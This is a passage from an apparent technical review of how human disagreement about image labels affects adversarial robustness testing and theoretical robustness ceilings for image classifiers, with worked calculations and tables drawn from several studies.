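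The success rate depended heavily on the pair of digits. It was above 35% for 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but below 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8. The method works best with digits that people already find similar. Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs from nine broad ImageNet categories and found it easier to divide people with these than with digits. The most successful pairs included frog and turtle, and crab and insect.

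The success rule is lenient because each image has only about six answers (116,715 / 19,943 ≈ 5.9). A single vote out of six is 17%, so five votes for 7 and one for 3 make a success. Suppose that 95% of all people would read an image as 7 and 5% as 3. If everyone voted, the image would count as a bias. But the chance that at least one of six voters says 3 is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%.

Entropy is just as sensitive, since one dissenting vote in six raises it from 0 to 0.65 bits. Careless clicks inflate the success rate less than they might seem to, because a random click usually lands on a digit other than the second target. Still, the success rate is not the share of images that split people nearly evenly.

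A follow-up with faces, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), generated 1,678 faces with expressions between two emotions and collected about 13 answers for each. It set a stricter minimum for each target emotion: more than 25% of the answers, or at least four out of 13. The two emotions together needed 60% of the answers, a lower share than in the earlier study, and nearly 80% of the faces reached that combined share. The faces appeared for only 200 milliseconds, so haste may account for some of the disagreement.

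To test whether classifiers can predict which images people will disagree on, Wei and colleagues compared the entropy of each classifier's probabilities with the entropy of the human answers. For a small version of VGG, the rank correlation was 0.08, so its uncertainty was almost no help in predicting people's. They then trained it further on equal parts of MNIST and variMNIST, using the human answers as labels, and the correlation rose to 0.74.

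The starting value may be artificially low, because Wei and colleagues selected the images by classifier confidence. The final value is impressive given that six answers give only a rough estimate of an image's entropy. A network trained on human answers could therefore help flag doubtful images of the same kind, whereas the uncertainty of a classifier without that training would be a poor guide. The network would still need human answers for training, and it may not work on images from a different generator.

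### Images tailored to two people

A split vote can come from guesswork or from stable differences between people. Wei and colleagues tested for stable differences by making images for particular pairs of people.

The researchers brought 18 participants into a laboratory in groups of three, with three pairs per group and 18 pairs in all. Each participant first labelled about 500 variMNIST images, and the researchers adapted a network to that person's answers. For each pair, they generated about 180 new images that one person's network labelled as one digit and the other person's network labelled as another. A trial succeeded if one person chose one of these two target digits and the other person chose the other.

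Tailoring raised the success rate by only about three percentage points over the first-round images, but when the two people disagreed, they did so in the intended direction about 12 points more often. The second result is more informative because if people were only guessing, the networks could not have learned who would say 3 and who would say 7, and tailoring could not have affected the direction of the disagreement.

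Some differences between people are therefore stable enough to predict from a few hundred answers. The verdict on an ambiguous image depends partly on who judges it, which is a particular problem when there are only two judges.

### Discarding the images that assessors dispute

Software engineers who test classifiers with generated images often use two human assessors per image. Riccio and Tonella compared five test generators in this way. The starting class was the digit 5 for MNIST and for a set of house-number photographs, and pizza for ImageNet. The generators altered each image until a classifier assigned it a different class. Workers on Mechanical Turk then chose the class they saw or said that the image did not belong to the task.

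Riccio and Tonella counted an image as valid if both assessors gave it a class and as invalid if both rejected it. They discarded images on which the assessors disagreed. Label preservation is the share of valid images that people still assigned to the original class:

| Generator | What it alters | MNIST | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | brightness or patches of pixels | 92% | 79% | 94% |
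| DLFuzz | pixels, by adding noise | 99% | 50% | 95% |
| Sinvad | the latent vector | 58% | 9% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | early layers of a generative network | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | the curves that outline a digit | 93% | 9% | – |

The assessors accepted 90% of Sinvad's undisputed house-number images as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. The classifier was right to stop labeling the rest "5", so validity alone is not enough to show that a classifier was wrong to change its label.

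The percentages leave out the disputed images, and there were many of them. Assessors disagreed on 24% to 32% of the house numbers, depending on the generator, and on half of Sinvad's ImageNet pictures. Sinvad's 83% on ImageNet comes from very few images:

- it generated 20 images;
- the assessors disagreed on 10, which left the calculation;
- they agreed that 4 of the others were invalid;
- of the 6 valid images, 5 still showed a pizza.

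Sinvad's 83% is 5 out of 6 images, but it generated 20, so the confirmed pizzas make up 25% of its output. If all ten disputed images were also acceptable pizzas, that share would be 75%. Similarly, DeepXplore's 79% on house numbers is 41 out of 52 valid images, but it generated 100.

Discarding disputed images can also reverse a comparison. Imagine two generators that each make 100 images of the digit 5. Generator A makes 60 clear 5s and 40 clear 6s. Generator B makes 60 clear 5s and 40 shapes that people are equally likely to read as 5 or 6. Two assessors will agree on about half of those 40 shapes by chance, 10 times on 5 and 10 times on 6. The researcher discards the other 20 and reports

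(60 + 10) / 80 = 87.5%

label preservation for B, compared with 60% for A. Both made the same number of clear 5s, but B looks much better because it made ambiguous images instead of clearly wrong ones. The ten shapes that both assessors happened to call a 5 also stay in the test, where they look like settled cases.

Maryam and colleagues, including Riccio, again used two assessors and counted an image as valid only if both gave it a class. They say they excluded disputed images, but they calculated validity as a percentage of all the images that fooled the classifier, so a disputed image lowers validity as much as an invalid one does. They calculated label preservation as a percentage of the valid images only. The table shows how these choices affect the diffusion model's results at the larger of two search steps. The last column uses all the images that fooled the classifier as the denominator.

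| Task | Images that fooled the classifier | Valid | Original class kept | Share of valid images | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87 | 35 | 12 | 34% | 14% |
| House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 | 18% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 54 | 37 | 69% | 43% |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 87 | 82 | 46 | 56% | 53% |
| ImageNet, pizza | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% | 86% |

The last column is a cautious minimum, since most people might still assign some of the disputed images to their original class. It still gives a better idea of how many apparent errors are real. On house numbers, two people confirmed the original digit in only 4 of the 95 images that a test without human judges would have counted as errors.

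The generator's settings also affect how many of its images people accept. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) describes a way to keep latent vectors closer to typical ones. In a small check, two assessors accepted 44% of the MNIST images generated without this restriction (11 of 25) and 80% at the best setting.

### "Unsure" answers and disagreement

Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, used more raters and reported ambiguity separately. They compared their own generator, HyNeA, with Mimicry, which blends two latent vectors, and with the search program from Maryam and colleagues' benchmark. Eleven people rated one batch of the ImageNet test images, and nine rated the other. For each image, raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" when asked whether an object of the original class was present.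 The ambiguity score is the share of "unsure" answers.

The published label-preservation scores are averages with a measure of spread. Both numbers fit a scoring rule in which "unsure" counts as half a "yes", which makes it possible to work out the approximate share of each answer:

| Generator | Yes | No | Unsure | Label-preservation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 77.5% | 20% | 2.5% | 0.79 |
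| Maryam and colleagues' program | 42.5% | 50% | 7.5% | 0.46 |
| Mimicry | 25% | 67.5% | 7.5% | 0.29 |

HyNeA clearly keeps the original class more often than Mimicry does. The comparison with the benchmark program is weaker, because raters saw only four of its images.

The low ambiguity scores measure only how often individual raters said they were unsure. If five raters are sure that a picture shows a stingray and five are sure that it does not, its ambiguity score is zero. Weissl and colleagues also report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.336, a measure of agreement between raters on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If it refers to the question about the object, two raters agreed on an image only about 64% of the time, so far more images divided the raters than the "unsure" rate suggests.

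Naming the intended class in the question may also have raised label preservation, as it raised acceptance in Tsipras and colleagues' study.

Some current work uses even less human checking. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) start from a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model adds unusual details, an image generator draws the scene, and an object detector checks that the dragonfly is there. The program keeps the passing image on which a classifier has the highest loss, then adds another detail to that image's caption. After up to three rounds, classifiers were about 45% less accurate than on the original photographs.

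To check the detector, Sivakumar and colleagues showed 699 images to seven people, about 100 each, who could choose the intended class, the classifier's answer, both or neither. Offering "both" is better than asking a yes-or-no question, because the added details often put a second object in the scene. Across six classifiers, the detail that most often produced the hardest image was a hot-air balloon, and ImageNet has a class for balloons. "Balloon" can then be a second correct answer that the test counts as an error, like "keyboard" for the desk photograph.

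The person and the detector agreed on 521 of the 699 images. In 79 cases the detector found the intended object and the person did not. Only one person judged each image, so it is impossible to tell how many of these disagreements come from detector errors, careless answers, or images that people would disagree about. The study reports how well the detector matched the respondents, but not how often the respondents answered "both".

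### A contest for misleading photographs

Contestants can also look for a classifier's errors among real photographs. In the contest that Parrish and colleagues studied, ten people searched Open Images, a collection of about nine million photographs with mostly machine-made labels. They submitted pairs of a photograph and one of 23 labels, such as "bird", "chopsticks" or "coach", where they thought the classifier was wrong. Raters failed to reach a two-thirds majority on 4,104 pairs (38.5%), and Parrish and colleagues examined whether the label, the wording of the task or the raters' country could explain the disagreement.

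People failed to reach a two-thirds majority on 87% of the "coach" pairs, 52% of the "bird" pairs and 8% of the "chopsticks" pairs. Coaching is hard to recognise in a still picture. Birds are easy to recognise, but contestants had submitted paintings of birds, team mascots and whole roast chickens. Raters could see what these pictures showed and still disagree about whether the word "bird" applied, so sharper images would not reduce this kind of disagreement.

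The wording had the largest measurable effect. As with the flycatcher photograph, 19 raters per pair answered the question directly, and for 8,326 of the pairs another 14 judged a machine's answer instead. The verdict changed between the two tasks for 35.8% of these pairs. Only 15 pairs went from a clear "yes" to a clear "no" or the reverse. The others moved into or out of the disputed group:

| Change from the first task to the second | Pairs |
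|---|---|
| disputed to clear | 1,886 |
| clear to disputed | 1,078 |
| "yes" to "no", or "no" to "yes" | 15 |

The wording cannot explain all of these changes. The second group was smaller, consisted of different people and had no Canadian members. Chance alone can also move a pair across the two-thirds threshold. Still, whether a photograph counts as ambiguous can change, even with 14 or 19 votes.

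The raters' country mattered less on average but could make a large difference for a single picture. For one drawing of a bird, 92% of the raters in the United States accepted the label, while 86% of those in India were unsure. In a statistical model that first removed differences between individual raters, wording alone accounted for 7.9% of the remaining variation, the label for 5.7%, the country for 1.0%, and other causes for the rest.

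Parrish and colleagues counted classifier errors only on the 6,564 pairs with a two-thirds majority. This standard was looser than the unanimous verdict that Brown and colleagues required for pictures of birds and bicycles. Of the 6,564 pairs, 27% fooled none of six classifiers and 11% fooled all six. Because people often disagreed about "bird", leaving out the disputed pairs reduced that label's share from 26% of submissions to about 21% of scored pairs.

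## What uncertain labels imply in theory for robustness

Disagreement among people about labels makes it hard to tell whether an attack has succeeded, and it may also limit how robust a classifier can become. Zhang and Evans, in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, use human votes to estimate an upper limit on robust accuracy. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that attacking a training image changes how people would label it, but the image keeps its old label, so the classifier learns from wrong labels.

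### Label uncertainty

Zhang and Evans score each image by how far people's answers depart from its gold label:

label uncertainty = 1 − (share of votes for the gold label) + (largest share for any other class).

If 55% of people choose the gold label "cat", 40% choose "dog" and the rest choose other classes, the score is 1 − 0.55 + 0.40 = 0.85. Some other votes give these scores:

| Share for the gold label | Largest share for another class | Label uncertainty |
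|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 (the rest scattered) | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Votes against the gold label raise the score more when they all go to one class than when they are spread over several. Unlike entropy, the score also depends on which class is the gold label. A seven-to-three vote scores 0.6 if the majority chose the gold label and 1.4 if the minority did, though the entropy is the same in both cases.

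A score above 1 means that another class ranked above the gold label, so the image is probably mislabelled. An average over many images doesn't separate mislabelling from ambiguity. Ten images with an average score of 0.2 could be ten slightly ambiguous images, or nine clear ones and one that is mislabelled.

Zhang and Evans calculated the scores from the CIFAR-10H votes that Peterson and colleagues collected. More than 80% of the 10,000 test images score below 0.1. The paper also reports that around 2% of the images score above 0.7 and "some 400" score above 1.2. These figures can't both be right, because 2% of 10,000 is 200 and every image above 1.2 is also above 0.7.

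The 400 is probably the mistake, because the paper uses the 2% figure again in a later calculation, and the workers in Northcutt and colleagues' study rejected the gold label for only 54 images in the same test set. The votes are public, so anyone who needs the exact number can recount them.

### Uncertainty among a classifier's mistakes

Zhang and Evans expected classifiers to make more of their mistakes on uncertain images. They trained several network designs, some normally and some with adversarial training, and saved copies of each at regular intervals. For each copy, they averaged the label uncertainty of the unperturbed test images it misclassified. This average rose as the classifiers became more accurate, much as bad labels account for a larger share of a better classifier's errors.

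For the leading robust classifiers on RobustBench at the time, the average score of the misclassified images was between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for all test images. The mistakes therefore fall disproportionately on uncertain images, but most are still on fairly clear ones. Scores can't be negative, so if the average is 0.23, at most 0.23 / 0.85 ≈ 27% of the mistakes can be on images at least as contested as the one with the 55–40 vote.

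### From mistakes to a ceiling

The ceiling comes from an argument about where a classifier's mistakes lie. The classifier's error region, E, is the set of all images it gets wrong.

1. An attack with a limit of ε succeeds on an image if E contains some image within a distance of ε.
2. The robust error is therefore the share of images that lie in E or within ε of it. This enlarged region is written E_ε.
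3. If the classifier gets at least 8% of unattacked images wrong, E must contain at least 8% of all images.
4. Of all the regions that large, one has the fewest other images within reach. No classifier with at least 8% clean error can be more robust than one whose mistakes fill exactly that region.

In symbols, the task is to minimise μ(E_ε) subject to μ(E) ≥ α, where μ is the share of images in a region and α is the clean error. The ceiling is 1 minus this minimum.

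Earlier theorists had already used this argument. Zhang and Evans object that it ignores the labels, so randomly reassigning every label would not change the ceiling. The best error region can also be one that no real classifier would get wrong. They prove this for a simple case in which two classes form round clouds of points, with the border halfway between them. The best place for the mistakes is the edge of one cloud farthest from the border. A classifier with that error region would fail only on the easiest cases.

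They therefore also require the average label uncertainty in E to be at least γ. They set γ to 0.17, the lower end of the range they had measured. This requirement rules out some regions and adds none, so the minimum cannot fall and the ceiling cannot rise.

Suppose, for example, that a classifier must get eight of 100 images wrong. Eight clear pictures of ships form a tight group, with only two other images within the attacker's reach. If the classifier gets these eight wrong, an attack succeeds on ten images and the ceiling on robust accuracy is 90%. Now suppose the eight mistakes must include some uncertain images, which lie between cats and dogs and have more neighbours. The best set of eight that meets this requirement has ten other images within reach, so an attack succeeds on 18 images and the ceiling falls to 82%.

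Nobody can check every region of a space with 3,072 dimensions, so Zhang and Evans used a step-by-step search. They split the CIFAR-10 test images into two halves. A program used one half to build a region out of cubes, each containing all the images whose pixel values differ from a central image's by no more than a set amount. At each step, it rejected cubes with an average label uncertainty below 0.17 and, from the rest, added the one that put the fewest extra images within reach. Zhang and Evans then used the other half to measure the region and its surroundings.

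For a limit of 8/255 and a clean error of 8%, the estimated ceiling on robust accuracy is about 90% without the label condition and about 82% with it. The best robust classifier at the time had roughly that clean error and a robust accuracy of 66%. The label condition thus accounts for a third of the gap between the 90% ceiling and that classifier's robust accuracy.

### How firm the estimate is

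The 82% figure applies only to classifiers with a clean error of at least 8%. A perfect classifier has no error region, so the argument gives no upper bound for it. With a clean error of about 5%, the label condition makes much less difference at the usual limit. The table gives the average of five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Pixel limit | Ceiling without the label condition | Ceiling with it |
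|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 93.9% (0.3) | 92.6% (1.1) |
| 8/255 | 92.4% (0.3) | 91.0% (1.0) |
| 16/255 | 87.9% (1.2) | 83.8% (2.4) |

At 8/255 the drop is 1.4 points, compared with 8 points when the clean error is 8%. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison has a clean error of 6.4%, which falls between the two cases, and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. That accuracy is 7 to 16 points below the estimated ceilings, so uncertain labels leave much of the model's weakness unexplained.

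The search may also miss the best region. A better region would have fewer images within reach, so finding it would raise the limit calculated from the images used for the search. The 82% is therefore an estimate and could be too low. Zhang and Evans prove that such estimates approach the true value as the number of images and the complexity of the regions grow, but they had only 5,000 images for the search.

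Errors in the votes matter too. The proof allows for them by treating γ as uncertain by up to δ/α, where δ is the average error in an image's vote shares, added up over all classes. Suppose that 95% of people would choose the gold label of an image and 5% one other class. With 51 votes, the total error is about 0.05 on average. If three in ten images are like this and the rest have no error, δ is 0.015, and at a clean error of 8% the allowance is

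0.015 / 0.08 ≈ 0.19.

That is larger than γ, so the proof can't guarantee that the label condition lowers the true ceiling. This is a worst case in which all the errors fall inside E and point the same way. In practice most of them would cancel out, so the estimate is probably more accurate than the proof guarantees.

Zhang and Evans use the attacked-image definition of error, whereas RobustBench uses the original-label definition, so the ceiling and the published scores are not strictly comparable. Bartoldson and colleagues' human estimate of 90.46% differs from both because it measures people's answers, not where a classifier's mistakes lie.

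### Abstaining on uncertain images

If uncertain images cause many failures, a classifier should do better when it can decline to classify them. Zhang and Evans tested this on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier by removing the 2% of test images with a label uncertainty above 0.7. Accuracy on unattacked images rose from 89.7% to 90.3%, and robust accuracy from 59.5% to 60.4%.

The gain is small because so few images are involved. Even if the classifier had failed on all 200 of them, robust accuracy could only have risen to 0.595 / 0.98 ≈ 60.7%. The published percentages make it possible to work out how it did on the removed images:

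- before the removal, it withstood the attack on 0.595 × 10,000 = 5,950 images;
- afterwards, it withstood the attack on 0.604 × 9,800 ≈ 5,919 images;
- so it had withstood the attack on only about 31 of the 200 images removed.

The classifier's robust accuracy is about 15% on the most uncertain images, compared with 59.5% overall. But these images account for only about 169 of its 4,050 failures, or 4%. Human disagreement that exists before an attack therefore explains very little of this classifier's weakness on CIFAR-10. The share could be larger on ImageNet, where many more images have several correct labels.

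The test also relied on human votes that a deployed classifier would not have. Zhang and Evans tried to find uncertain images automatically with an algorithm that uses a network's predictions to look for labelling errors. More than 75% of the images it flagged had a label uncertainty below 0.5, and over 30% scored exactly 0. A deployed system would also have to judge uncertainty from an image that an attacker may already have altered.

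### A much lower ceiling from overlapping classes

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, calculate a ceiling of 67.49% on certified robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of only 2/255. Certified robust accuracy is the share of images for which a mathematical proof rules out any successful attack.

Zhang and Sun start from the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach when the same image may belong to more than one class. If 55% of such images are cats, 40% are dogs and the rest are something else, the best possible answer is "cat", and it is wrong 45% of the time. Robustness also requires every image within the perturbation limit to receive the same answer. Zhang and Sun represent this by spreading each image's label evenly over its neighbourhood. This mixes the classes further where the neighbourhoods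 of cats and dogs overlap, and they prove that it can never reduce the Bayes error. They then count every image too close to a border between classes as one on which no classifier can be robust.

This calculation requires the probability of every possible image in each class. Zhang and Sun estimated these probabilities by placing a smooth bump around each known image and adding up the bumps. Because there are thousands of dimensions and only thousands of images, the estimated overlap between classes depends heavily on the width of the bumps.

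Results on RobustBench suggest that the estimated overlap is too large. The top model classifies 75.28% of images correctly even when AutoAttack may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. If the 67.49% ceiling for changes of up to 2/255 were correct, AutoAttack would have missed a successful change within that smaller limit on nearly 8% of the test images. This is possible, because AutoAttack can fail to find a successful change that exists, but it is unlikely.

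A simpler bound in the same paper shows that the unavoidable robust error is at least Kβ / (K − 1), where β is the Bayes error and K is the number of classes. Zhang and Sun report Bayes errors of 3.1% to 5.2% for their two image collections. With ten classes and the higher figure, the unavoidable error is at least 5.8%, so the ceiling on robust accuracy is about 94%. The other 27 points come from the estimated positions of the class borders and the requirement of robustness near them. Human votes on the original images provide no evidence for either.

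### Label noise in adversarial training

In adversarial training, each attacked image keeps the label of its original. Dong and colleagues treat the attacked image's true label as a random draw from a distribution, like the answer of one person picked at random. Label noise is the share of training images whose recorded label differs from the drawn one.

They first show that the noise is at least as large as the average total variation distance between the distribution of recorded labels and the distribution of true labels. For example, if seven of ten recorded labels are "cat" and three are "dog", while three of ten true labels are "cat" and seven are "dog", at least four of the ten pairs must differ however they are matched, which gives the total variation distance of 0.4. For a finite training set, the theorem subtracts an allowance for chance from this lower bound. With 50,000 images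 and 95% confidence, the allowance is only about 0.006.

The next step is to show that an attack moves the true distribution. For a one-step attack of size ε, the combined result is

noise ≥ (ε/2) × (1 − q) × (σₘ/L) − (ε²/4) × σ_M − √(log(2/δ) / 2N),

with probability 1 − δ, where

- q is the average true probability of the recorded labels before the attack;
- L is the fastest rate at which that probability can change as the image changes;
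- σₘ and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvature of the probability around the image;
- N is the number of training images.

The noise is at least a product of three terms minus a correction. The three terms are half the size of the attack, the doubt about the clean labels, and a ratio that describes the shape of the probability. The correction grows with the square of the attack's size and the allowance for chance.

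If the clean labels are certain, q is 1 and the leading term is zero. Both remaining terms are negative, so the theorem guarantees only that the noise exceeds a negative number, which is always true. The probability peaks where the label is completely certain, and it is flat at the peak, so a tiny step barely changes it. The theorem therefore predicts noise for images that were already doubtful, but implies nothing about an attack that makes a clear image ambiguous.

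Ignoring the allowance for chance, the bound also grows with attack size only up to ε = (1 − q)σₘ/(Lσ_M), then falls to zero at twice that size. Dong and colleagues describe label noise as proportional to attack size, but their formula supports this only for small attacks.

The proof's conditions are hard to meet for photographs. It requires σₘ to be greater than zero, so the probability must curve in every direction. If changing one background pixel doesn't change people's answers, the curvature in that direction is zero and the leading term disappears, even for an ambiguous image. The proof also assumes that the clean dataset has no labelling errors and that the attacker uses a classifier based on the true label distribution.

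Dong and colleagues extend the result to real classifiers by showing that an adversarially trained classifier's predictions come close to the true label distribution. Their error bound depends on how many small balls are needed to cover the training images. If no two images are close enough to share a ball, the bound can exceed 4 for ten classes, which makes it uninformative because total variation distance is never more than 1. Larger balls reduce this error but increase another.

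### The example with a shift of 0.1

Dong and colleagues also give an example that avoids most of these conditions. Take a set of identical images that everybody labels "cat". An attack lowers the probability of "cat" from 1 to 0.9 and divides the lost 0.1 equally among the other nine classes. The total variation distance is

½ × (0.1 + 9 × 0.1/9) = 0.1,

so at least about 10% of the recorded labels are wrong. In a training set of 50,000 images, that would be some 5,000 labels.

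The clean label in this example is certain, so the leading term of the theorem vanishes. The example assumes that the attack shifts the distribution by 0.1 and shows what would follow, but it gives no evidence that such a shift occurs.

The labels in this example are "wrong" only in the sense that they are too certain. Nine out of ten people still see a cat in every attacked image, so a majority vote would find no wrong labels. The classifier is trained on the label "cat" every time, whereas a training set with 10% random mistakes would give it contradictory labels for identical images. Overly certain labels therefore need not harm training in the same way as ordinary labelling mistakes.

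### Tests of the label-noise explanation

The theory is meant to explain robust overfitting, in which a classifier's robust accuracy on new images falls late in adversarial training. In one of Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, robust accuracy peaked at 47.35% and ended at 41.42%.

To separate the effect of the attacked images from the rest of adversarial training, they attacked 5,000 training images once, kept those attacked images fixed and trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The network clearly overfitted when the changes were large (for instance, 16/255), but it did not overfit on the unattacked images.

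As a control, Dong and colleagues added random Gaussian noise instead of an attack. They used changes as large as 80/255 to bring the test error to a similar level, and the network did not overfit, so altered pixels alone are not enough to cause overfitting. They conclude that the attack, unlike the noise, distorts the true labels.

The control does not rule out other explanations. Noise of up to 80/255 can make a 32-by-32-pixel photograph hard to recognize, so people might well disagree about the noisy images too. Unlike random noise, an attack also adds patterns that the attacked classifier associates with other classes, whether or not people notice them. Only human votes on both sets of images could show whether the labels had shifted in only one.

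Dong and colleagues also tried to repair the labels. They first trained one classifier adversarially, then used a softened version of its predictions, mixed with the original labels, to train a second:

| Labels for the attacked training images | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| original labels | 47.35% | 41.42% |
| half predictions, half original labels | 48.76% | 46.33% |
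| 80% predictions, with the mixture and softening chosen automatically | 49.05% | 48.80% |

The new labels almost eliminated the late decline, and similar improvements appeared on two other datasets. This is good evidence that softer labels help adversarial training, but weaker evidence that they help by matching what people see, because softer labels discourage overconfidence even when they don't match what people see.

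None of these experiments measured how people would label the attacked images. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the true label distributions are unknown. For one check, they blended pairs of photographs and used the blending proportions as the true label shares. Zhang and Evans had real human votes, but only on unattacked images.

Bartoldson and colleagues' study allows a rough guess at the missing number. If people's answers did not change on the images that the classifier got right, the attack lowered raters' accuracy by about 6.6 points on average over all the test images. The average total variation distance between answers before and after the attack is then at least 0.066, because that distance is never smaller than the fall in the gold label's share. A shift of 0.1 is therefore plausible at 8/255. But the guess has the same weaknesses as that small study, and it is about test images,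 whereas the theory is about training images.

### Without a pixel limit

Most of this theory depends on distance and does not carry over to unrestricted attacks. If an attacker may turn any image into any other, a single misclassified image puts all images in E_ε. The ceiling then drops to zero for every imperfect classifier, however well people agree on the labels. A useful ceiling would need some other restriction, such as a fixed image generator or a limited number of attempts.

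The ceiling also weights images by how often they occur in the test set, but an attacker can generate images that would almost never occur there. CIFAR-10H has no human votes on such images, and their label uncertainty cannot be computed because they have no gold label. The class the generator was asked to draw could serve as the gold label, but then a high score might only mean that the generator drew the wrong thing.

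Dong and colleagues' formula for the effect of an attack also fails, because it describes small steps from a labelled original and its negative term dominates as the steps grow. Their inequality between label noise and total variation distance still applies because it doesn't involve a pixel limit. Suppose a researcher asks a generator for handwritten 5s, labels every image as a 5, and finds that on average only 60% of people read the images as 5s. The average distance between the recorded and true labels is then 0.4, and in a large collection at least about 40% of the labels are wrong by the theory's definition. The researcher can calculate this only after people have labelled the generated images.

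## Rules for scoring robustness when people disagree

A robustness score depends on which answers to an attacked image count as correct. Suppose that 51 people label each of four attacked images and that a classifier gets all four wrong by the gold label:

| Image | Gold label | Human votes on the attacked image | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | 50 cat, 1 dog | dog |
| B | cat | 28 cat, 20 dog, 3 other | dog |
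| C | mouse | 24 mouse, 23 keyboard, 4 monitor | keyboard |
| D | horse | 30 deer, 15 horse, 6 other | deer |

The images are hypothetical. A is a clear error, B is an ambiguous image, C is a multi-label image like the desk photograph, and D is an image in which the attack has changed what most people see. Here is how seven rules score them:

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
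| The answer must match the gold label | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0/4 | published; the usual test |
| Only images with at least 95% agreement count | wrong | left out | left out | left out | 0/1 | illustration; the published rule requires unanimity |
| Only images on which at least half the people chose the gold label count | wrong | wrong | left out | left out | 0/2 | illustration; the published rule uses four raters |
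| The answer must match the most common human answer | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | 1/4 | published for language tasks |
| The answer must have at least 25% of the votes | wrong | right | right | right | 3/4 | illustration; published in another form for unattacked images |
| Expected agreement: the share of people who gave the classifier's answer | 1/51 | 20/51 | 23/51 | 30/51 | 74/204 | published for language tasks |
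| Expected agreement as a share of the best attainable | 1/50 | 20/28 | 23/24 | 30/30 | 74/132 | illustration |

The choice of rule can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second classifier answers "cat" on A and names classes that nobody chose on B, C and D. It beats the first classifier under the gold-label rule, with one correct answer to none, but loses under expected agreement, with 50 votes to 74.

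### The gold label

Under the usual rule, a classifier's score is the share of attacked images x′ for which its answer, h(x′), equals the gold label, g. This rule needs no new human labels, anyone can repeat the test, and every classifier is scored against the same labels. With a small limit on pixel changes, the gold label is also usually right. Even on the images that Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier got wrong, people chose the gold label more often than not.

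The rule fails on D because a classifier that outputs "horse" gets full credit, although only 15 of 51 people see a horse, and one that outputs "deer" gets none. The score therefore favours classifiers that do not respond to changes people can see, like the one that still output "3" after Tramèr and colleagues had turned the digit into a 5.

### Unanimity and the bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown and colleagues proposed a much stricter standard for a contest in which attackers could submit any image. A classifier had to answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and it lost if it made a single confident mistake, which meant naming one class when every human judge named the other. In symbols, an attack succeeds if all judges choose the same class c and h(x′) is neither c nor "abstain".

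At least three judges would look at each image and answer separately whether it contained a bird and whether it contained a bicycle. To choose a "definitely" option, a judge would also have to be confident that no other judge would guess the opposite. An image would count only if every judge was sure that one class was present and the other absent. The object would also have to fill at least half of the picture, be fully visible, and be real rather than a toy or a drawing.

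The organisers did not penalise a classifier for abstaining on an attacked image. To stop it from abstaining on everything, they required it to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary photographs correctly. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half of the prize money.

Requiring unanimity means that nobody can reasonably dispute a failure. If everyone labels a picture a bird and the classifier labels it a bicycle, the classifier is wrong, and an attacker may need only one such picture. The classifier can also sensibly abstain on images like B. But the benefit may be small on ordinary test sets. When Zhang and Evans removed the most uncertain 2% of CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

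A unanimity rule excludes images that divide people, so it can't measure how a classifier handles them. It also gets stricter as the number of judges grows. If 98% of people would call an image a cat, three judges will all call it a cat 94% of the time, but 51 judges will do so only 36% of the time. Requiring unanimity would exclude even image A because of one stray vote, so the example uses a threshold of 95%.

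With three judges, a persistent attacker can get doubtful images accepted. Brown and colleagues allowed each team ten attacks a day, a limit they set because people had to judge the images. They expected that an attacker whose image the judges had rejected as ambiguous would usually upload a similar one rather than appeal. Suppose that half of all judges would have doubts about such images. Three judges will accept any one of them with a probability of 1/8, so the chance that at least one of ten gets through is

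1 − (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 74%,

if the judgments are independent. The proposal includes a remedy, since defenders could appeal to a review board, which could ask more judges.

### Accepting any correct label

Each image has a set S of accepted classes, and an answer is correct if h(x′) is in S. Beyer and colleagues published this rule with their ReaL labels for unattacked ImageNet photographs. It works best on C, where a keyboard is plainly visible and "keyboard" is a true answer.

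The evaluator must choose what share of the votes a class needs to belong in S. With a minimum of 25%, the example classifier gets three of four images right. With 40% it gets two. With 50% it gets only one, because neither "keyboard" nor "mouse" reaches the minimum, so image C has no correct answer.

Vote shares are also a poor measure of whether a class is present. People who can choose only one class tend to name the most prominent object, so a keyboard that everyone can see might get only 10% of the votes. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each class avoids this problem but leads people to accept too many labels.

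*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that adds a second object to the background of a picture, which leaves the main subject more intact when the image is altered to fool a classifier. The researchers made 5,400 images by combining 20 subjects, 30 target classes, three kinds of second object and three ways of generating the image. In 1,800 of them, the second object belongs to the target class. For example, one image shows a teapot in front of a castle, and the attacker wants the classifier to output "castle".

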